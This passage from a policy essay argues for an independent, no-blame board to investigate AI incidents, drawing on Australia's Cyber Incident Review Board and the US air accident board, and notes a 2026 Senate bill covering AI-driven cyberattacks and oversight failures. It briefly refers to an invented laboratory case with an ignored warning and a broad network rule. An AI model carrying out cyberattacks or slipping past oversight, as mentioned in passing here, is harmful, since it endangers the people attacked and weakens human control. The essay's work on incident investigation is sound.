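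A new board would need that power. Without it, the board could investigate developers only on terms they set, as METR did at OpenAI. The board should also be separate from any agency that punishes companies. Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board doesn't assign blame in its reviews, but it can demand documents from a company that won't provide them voluntarily. In the United States, claimants can't use the air accident board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use many of the facts it collects. The same arrangement would let an AI board explain what went wrong without deciding the distributor's case.

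In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal board. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the board would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. The oversight part could cover accidents like the laboratory's. But a company's staff may be less willing to talk to a board that is looking for the company's failures than to one that assigns no blame.

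The board could not investigate every report, so it might choose cases that caused serious harm, revealed a new kind of failure or resembled several earlier near misses. In the invented case, its published account could leave out the customers' names and the details of the portal's flaw, but describe the broken practice site, the broad network rule and the ignored warning on Friday. Other laboratories could then test for the same faults. The board should ask them a year later whether they had, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board tracks what happens to its own recommendations.
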